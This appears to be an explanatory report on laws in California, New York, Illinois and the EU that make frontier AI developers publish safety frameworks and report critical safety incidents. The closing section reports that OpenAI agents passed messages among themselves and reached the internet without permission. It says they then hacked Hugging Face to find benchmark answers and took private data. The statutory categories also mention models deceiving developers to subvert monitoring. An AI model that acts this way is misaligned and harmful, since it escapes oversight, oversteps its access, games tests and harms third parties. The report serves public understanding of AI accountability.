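# Laws that make AI developers disclose and answer for catastrophic failures

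## What counts as a catastrophe and which developers are covered

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts by running the program on vast amounts of text and other data. A few companies train models much larger and more capable than anyone else's. Legislators fear that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no person directing it, or escape its developer's control. The European Union passed a law aimed at the companies that build these models in 2024, followed by California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in 2026.

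Governments have four legal tools for making AI developers disclose and answer for catastrophic failures. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish, before anything goes wrong, how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Incident reporting rules require it to tell a public authority soon after something goes wrong. A civil penalty is what a developer pays the state for breaking a rule, such as failing to report an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Liability is the duty to pay for harm, and in the United States it comes mainly from older law on negligence, defective products and consumer protection. The new state laws use the first three tools and leave liability unchanged. In both California and New York, the new duties add to those under other law, so a developer can publish everything the state requires and still owe damages to people its model injures.

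### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill from State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and build the means to shut it down completely. The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". This covered mass casualties caused by certain weapons. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by crimes a model committed with little supervision. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model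 that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk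 setting.

Newsom then convened a group of academic experts. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) started from the premise that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of a technology that spreads this fast. It wanted outside evaluators to have access to models and legal protection for testing them, because companies' terms of service often forbid such research. It suggested protecting employees who report dangerous activity that violates a company's safety policy but no law, and it proposed a system for reporting AI incidents like those in aviation and medicine. The group conceded that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. According to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), it favored "adaptive" thresholds on the question that had defeated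 SB 1047.

SB 53 was an attempt to write those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the published safety plan and the incident reports but drops the shutdown requirement, the yearly audit and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The legislators noted in their findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently or in enough detail. Much of SB 53 therefore made an existing practice mandatory.

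New York similarly softened its bill after passing it. The original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with the legislature's agreement to change it. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which describes them as aligning the act with California's. The amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 almost clause for clause.

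Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, which neither of the other two states requires. The audit requirement revives part of SB 1047. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* phases in the duties, with the safety framework and audit requirements taking effect a year after the rest.

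| Law | Start date | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Disclosure, incident reports, civil penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | The same, with a dedicated state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | The same, with yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; fines on model providers from August 2, 2026 | Disclosure, risk management, incident reports, fines |
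| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Strict liability for defective products, including software |

### Catastrophic risk

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same terms. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: at least 51 people killed or seriously hurt, or lost and damaged property worth over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

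- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk, even when the harm would be large enough to qualify. The first is risk from information that the public can get in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. The other source cannot be a foundation model (the statutes' term for a general-purpose model), so a developer cannot excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model gives a similar one. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not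 materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage toward the $1 billion threshold.

These conditions can exclude incidents that meet the headline figures. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to plan and run an attack on a hospital network, approving each step, and 60 patients die. The case appears to fall outside all three headings because the model had human supervision, did not evade anyone's control and did not help with a listed weapon. SB 1047 would have covered it, since its definition of critical harm included a model providing "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That bill also had a residual category for other grave harms of comparable severity, whereas SB 53 and its successors cover only the harms they list.

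The single-incident condition has a similar effect. If a chatbot's advice contributed to the deaths of 200 users over a year, one at a time and in unrelated circumstances, the total would be four times the casualty threshold, but no single incident would come near it. These laws were written for sudden disasters and leave slow or scattered harm to liability law.

The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer must assess and plan for in advance. Developers must also report critical safety incidents after they happen. These incidents are defined separately, and in some cases the definition requires only one injury, or none.

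### Frontier models and large frontier developers

All three states base their definitions on the foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on extra data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

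Outsiders usually estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the training procedure works backward to find how the parameter should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

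6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold. With 300 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 9 × 10^25, just under it, but a further 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring it to 1.05 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model. Total size can be a poor guide, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula then counts only those active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the same 50 trillion tokens, far below the American states' threshold for a frontier model.

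In the European Union it probably is covered. The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to have them. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent. Systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it has no minimum number of deaths.

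The American laws add a test of company size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments, and inform the state about risks from internal use. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large. A minority investor's revenue would not normally count. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk category.

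### Five hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's output, which can transfer much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold. On the natural reading of SB 53, the large model's training does not count toward the small model's total, because the small model is a new model and not a modification of the old one. If the developer had instead cut down the large model and retrained what was left, the original computation probably would count. New York's first version of the RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, but the amendments removed that clause. California's legislators acknowledged in their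 findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. They also wrote the whistleblower chapter of SB 53 more broadly than the rest, so that an employee who handles catastrophic risks at a frontier developer can report concerns about any foundation model, including a distilled one.

Some developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), which anyone can then download and change. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a stranger removes its safeguards with a few days of fine-tuning. The altered model is arguably still a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the stranger is not a frontier developer in California or New York, where that status requires a person to have used, or to intend to use, the threshold amount of computing. Illinois omits those words,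 which leaves slightly more room to argue that the stranger qualifies. The original company remains responsible to the extent that it could foresee the alteration, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Anything smaller would have remained a derivative of the original. The European Commission's guidelines set the equivalent threshold at one third of the original model's training computation.

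The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it clearly covers a laboratory in Beijing or Paris that sells access to New Yorkers. Read literally, it also covers a foreign laboratory whose published weights a New York company runs on its own machines, even if the laboratory has never done business in the state. SB 53 has no comparable clause and applies to any "person" who meets the definitions. Neither law resolves whether a state could collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets.

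A laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but sold almost nothing, would be a frontier developer but not a large one, because its revenue is too low. It would have to produce transparency and incident reports but not a safety framework. Concealing a critical safety incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York's original version would have counted this laboratory as a large developer, because it defined one as a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Spending indicates how powerful a company's models are likely to be, whereas revenue indicates how easily it can afford compliance staff, and the two measures differ most for a well-funded laboratory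 that has yet to sell a product.

An accident that kills 40 people falls below the casualty threshold if nobody else is seriously injured. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries make 51 casualties, which is enough. Forty deaths with $1.2 billion in damage would also qualify, because the property threshold is independent. A low death toll doesn't prove that there was no catastrophic risk beforehand. If a model could foreseeably have helped release a pathogen among thousands of people, the developer had to plan for that danger, even if few people died. Families of the 40 could sue for negligence whether or not the accident qualifies, since negligence law has no minimum number of victims.

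### Simple thresholds or measured capability

Most of these cases are hard because the number of operations and a company's revenue are only indirect measures of danger. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test. The threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model may come to need far fewer than 10^26 operations. As chips get cheaper, unremarkable models cross the threshold. A capability test would avoid both errors by directly measuring whether a model can, for instance, guide a novice through making a pathogen.

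Nobody can apply a capability test until the model exists, and then the developer usually runs it. A company that wanted to avoid coverage could test less thoroughly, and an honest one could miss an ability that users discover months later. However, a developer knows roughly how many operations training will take before it starts, and an outsider can check the count against the chips and time used. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

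The precision a threshold needs also depends on the consequences of crossing it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commended the working group for recognizing that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. Mistakenly requiring a harmless model's developer to publish documents does little damage, but mistakenly banning the model's release does a great deal, so a crude threshold was much harder to defend for a ban like the one in SB 1047.

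SB 53 uses both kinds of test, one after the other. Computation and revenue determine which companies must write a safety framework, and in that framework each company must set out its own capability thresholds and how it tests for them. This is sensible for the models the law covers, but a capable distilled model can fall below the computation threshold, and then no one has a duty to examine it. The EU's power to designate such models is a better solution, though it leaves developers less certain whether they are covered. California has no equivalent power. Its Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure.

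## Disclosure before anything goes wrong

The American state laws require a large frontier developer to produce a safety framework, a transparency report for each new model, and regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The European Union asks for more technical detail, but developers give most of it to regulators in confidence.

| Document | Who produces it | Who receives it | When |
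|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (three states) | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report (three states) | All frontier developers; only large ones add risk summaries | The public | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Internal-use summary (three states) | Large frontier developers | A state agency, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
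| Technical documentation (EU AI Act) | Most providers of general-purpose models | EU and national authorities, on request | From release, with updates |
| Framework and model report (EU Code of Practice) | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Framework within five business days of adoption; report by release |

### What the state documents contain

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover in California. The developer must describe its capability thresholds and tests, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses a threshold, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include outside assessment, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risk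 that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight.

Illinois copied the ten subjects, while New York changed the instruction that precedes them. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. No state approves the framework in advance, and California does not require the developer to submit a copy. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and that office can add publication requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks.

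The basic transparency report is much less detailed. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A small frontier developer can complete the report without mentioning danger. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put everything in a system card, the technical report companies already tend to publish with a new model. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

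A developer must publish this report only when it makes a model available to others, and giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count. A company might therefore use a new model for months to write its own software and run experiments before it has to publish anything about the model. The internal-use summaries partly fill this gap. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to the new office in New York, and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York the office must agree to it.

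The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. New York's office may pass them to other parts of government. California's law expressly allows the state to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but has no such clause for internal-use summaries. The duty also covers only a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that rarely assesses its internal models will have little to send unless it has promised in its framework to assess them more often.

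All three states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For example, it might publish the result of a biological weapons test but withhold the questions. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 gives no agency a routine right to read the unredacted text, so the attorney general would probably have to seek it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

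### What Europe requires

Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process and data, the computation used to train it, and its energy consumption. The company must give this documentation to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority on request. It must also give a shorter set of information to businesses that build the model into their own products, and publish a summary of the content used for training. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluations and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models have systemic risk.

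The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It also prepares a report on each model, covering the risks it assessed, its test results, its safeguards, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It publishes summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does in another way.

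The important difference is that the EU AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever their frameworks say, so a weak framework does not reduce a company's obligations. The American states have no equivalent rule. Their advantage is that anyone can read the frameworks, including rivals, journalists and the company's own staff. Their laws also cover internal use directly, while the EU's duties apply mainly to models placed on the market, so a company may not have to report to Brussels on a model it never releases.

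### How a company's own document binds it

In each of the three states, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The state has to prove what the developer promised and that the developer did something else, but not that anyone was hurt or that the promise was wise. For large developers, the ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers what they say about complying with their frameworks.

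*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a good argument that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A test written into a statute in 2025 might be useless for the models of 2027, and a legislature could take a year to replace it, while a developer can revise its framework in days.

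The same arrangement rewards vague promises. Suppose two companies each release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The first promised 200 hours of attack testing by outsiders before any such release, but stopped after 150. The second promised suitable safeguards and did no outside testing. The first company was more careful, but it has broken its framework and the second probably has not. A lawyer would advise either company to make shorter and vaguer promises next time.

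A few provisions discourage vague frameworks. A framework with no real description of thresholds or safeguards may not be a "compliant document", and failing to publish a compliant one is a violation. New York's attorney general has a better argument on that point than California's, because New York's law includes the words "in detail". A developer that weakens a precise promise must also publish a justification, so the change is at least visible. However, none of these provisions sets a minimum level of safety, and a developer can satisfy them all with a clearly written framework that permits a great deal of risk.

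The 30-day rule leaves another gap. A developer that changes its framework on the day it releases a model has a month to publish the new version. Until then, outsiders would be judging the release against a document the company considers outdated. SB 53 does not settle whether the old version still binds the developer in the meantime.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these rules came in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The classification meant that OpenAI thought the model was good enough at coding to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

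According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

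OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

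The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the relevant documents he did not find the criteria ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. The group added that even if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so outside groups cannot force a ruling.

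Much depends on how a court would read an ambiguous framework, and the statute has no rule for this. Courts often resolve an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, which would help the critics, but they also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly, which would help OpenAI. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 directs courts to construe the act "liberally", but a company's framework is not part of the act.

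If the critics' reading prevailed, good faith would protect OpenAI only in part. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If OpenAI honestly misunderstood what its framework required, it could therefore be cleared of misleading the public and still be in violation for not following the framework. The size of the penalty would depend on how severe the violation was.

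If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The attorney general would presumably have to prove that it did, using tests that OpenAI itself considers inconclusive. A developer could avoid this problem by promising to apply the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out long-range autonomy, but the law does not require it to.

OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it could have amended the framework before the release to say that high cybersecurity risk alone did not call for the safeguards. SB 53 would have allowed this as long as the company published the change with a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason. Johnston said the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate the plan or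 lie about it.

### Outside audits

The Midas Project had to work from what OpenAI chose to publish. SB 53 has no routine check on whether a developer follows its framework, so it produces little evidence of how well developers comply. From 2027, California must publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents and on whistleblower complaints, but no official has to report on compliance with frameworks. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version, the audits would have started only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

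Illinois kept the idea and requires a yearly audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The statute limits the audit to the section that contains the disclosure duties, so the auditor examines the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and whether the company's statements are true, but not whether the company met the separate deadlines for reporting incidents.

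The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The state agency and the attorney general also get a redacted copy.

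An audit would have helped in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, because the auditor could have seen which safeguards were running, read the internal discussion of what the framework meant, and put a signed conclusion on record. An adverse finding carries no automatic penalty in Illinois, but it would give the attorney general a detailed account of the breach. Audits do much less about vague promises. If a company follows a weak framework that covers the ten subjects, the auditor will have to report that it complied. The company also picks and pays its auditor, and the act does not require it to change auditors periodically, so a lenient firm could keep the work indefinitely.

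California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, designation criteria and withdrawal procedure. AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Registered auditors must follow independence rules, such as not seeking a job with the company they are auditing, and the public can report misconduct.

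Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. The two laws regulate who may perform audits, while Illinois specifies which developers must be audited. The difference matters most for the worst companies. In California, a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one, and the public will not know whether it had something to hide or just wanted to save money. In Illinois, failing to get a required audit is a violation. SB 813 does give developers a mild incentive to volunteer, because an audit performed to a recognized standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

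McNerney's office also describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia. The count depends on which laws qualify. According to DLA Piper (2026), Virginia's law only directs officials to study whether such a system would work.

Industry groups in Illinois and California objected that there are no settled standards to audit against. While the Illinois bill was in committee, one legislator complained that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Amendments then specified who could conduct audits, following suggestions from Anthropic and others, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. TechNet, a technology trade association, still objected that the state would be asking private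 firms for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. In California, AB 1405 proposed registering auditors. The state's Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft premature because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing.

The objection has some merit for the first few years. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open, and the first auditors will largely have to invent their methods. But the objection applies more to judging whether a model is safe than to the narrower task in Illinois. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Vague promises are harder to audit because the auditor has to decide what they mean.

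### Three laws or one

Developers complain more broadly that they will face different rules in every state. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law. In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies went to the White House to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation.

The states' disclosure rules are so far more uniform than the complaint about a patchwork suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a single template, and their texts support that description. A developer that wrote one framework in enough detail for New York could publish the same document in California and Illinois. The extra work is mostly administrative. Developers send internal-use summaries to three different agencies. New York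 and Illinois, but not California, require a large frontier developer to file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The developer renews that statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules.

The Illinois audit is the only requirement likely to raise a developer's costs much, and a federal law would not necessarily remove it. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a state-designated federal standard, but that standard must require equivalent outside audits. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", might qualify. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license verification organizations and require large frontier developers to hire them.

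## When a US developer must report an incident

California, New York and Illinois require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a model's dangerous behavior to the state if it counts as a "critical safety incident", even if the developer followed its safety framework exactly. The three statutes define the term in almost identical words, so a gap in California's definition is also a gap in the other two.

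### Four kinds of critical safety incident

An event qualifies if it fits any one of these categories:

- Weights: someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
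- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The weights and loss-of-control categories require only one injured person, and the injury need not be serious. The catastrophe category is harder to interpret. Arnold and Llerena (2026) take it to require harm on the full scale that defines a catastrophic risk (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The wording also allows a broader reading, because a catastrophic risk exists before anyone is hurt and can materialize on a smaller scale than feared. Suppose a model helped someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and 20 people died. An attorney general could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized,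 and the statutes do not settle the point.

On either reading, a developer has nothing to report in the first three categories until someone is hurt or property is lost, so the report cannot help anyone prevent that harm. Arnold and Llerena object that the government and the public will already know about events on that scale. This is slightly overstated, since a hospital or a police force might know about the deaths without knowing that a model contributed to them.

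Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and all of its conditions must be met. The statutes don't define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". They cover unreleased models, and the states' reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
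| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
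| First yearly summary due | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

When the deadline starts running matters as much as its length. In California, a company that suspects its model is deceiving it could investigate for weeks and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. New York and Illinois rule out that argument by starting the count when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened an online portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

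If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. For example, it would not apply if a developer lost control of a model that then began interfering with hospital equipment, but the model had not yet injured anyone or deceived the developer. Other laws might still require a warning.

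The required report is brief. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use, and California requires the same. By comparison, Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 intrusion ran to 23 pages (Fortune, 2026). A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

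Incident reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states. California and Illinois let officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York lets its office share them with any other government body. No state requires the developer to notify the victim, and none of the sharing provisions mentions private companies. The yearly summaries must be anonymized and aggregated, and it will be hard to do this and keep them useful because so few companies train frontier models.

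Members of the public can also report an incident, so a company that a model has attacked could presumably file a report itself. The states must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Under all three laws, if the federal government adopts an equivalent reporting standard and the state designates it, a developer can comply by following that standard, although New York still requires a copy of each report.

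### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to training runs in the spring. On May 12, an agent that was meant to work alone left a message for others. On May 26, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in early July did not understand the significance of that activity.

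On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and had rebuilt the service by July 8, which erased the agents' messages. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve an answer. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that, to measure its models' full ability, it ran this test without the filters that normally stop them from attempting high-risk hacking.

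By July 8 the agents were again communicating and reaching the internet. They were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so they searched other companies' systems for answers. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). They took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Most of the agents behind the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

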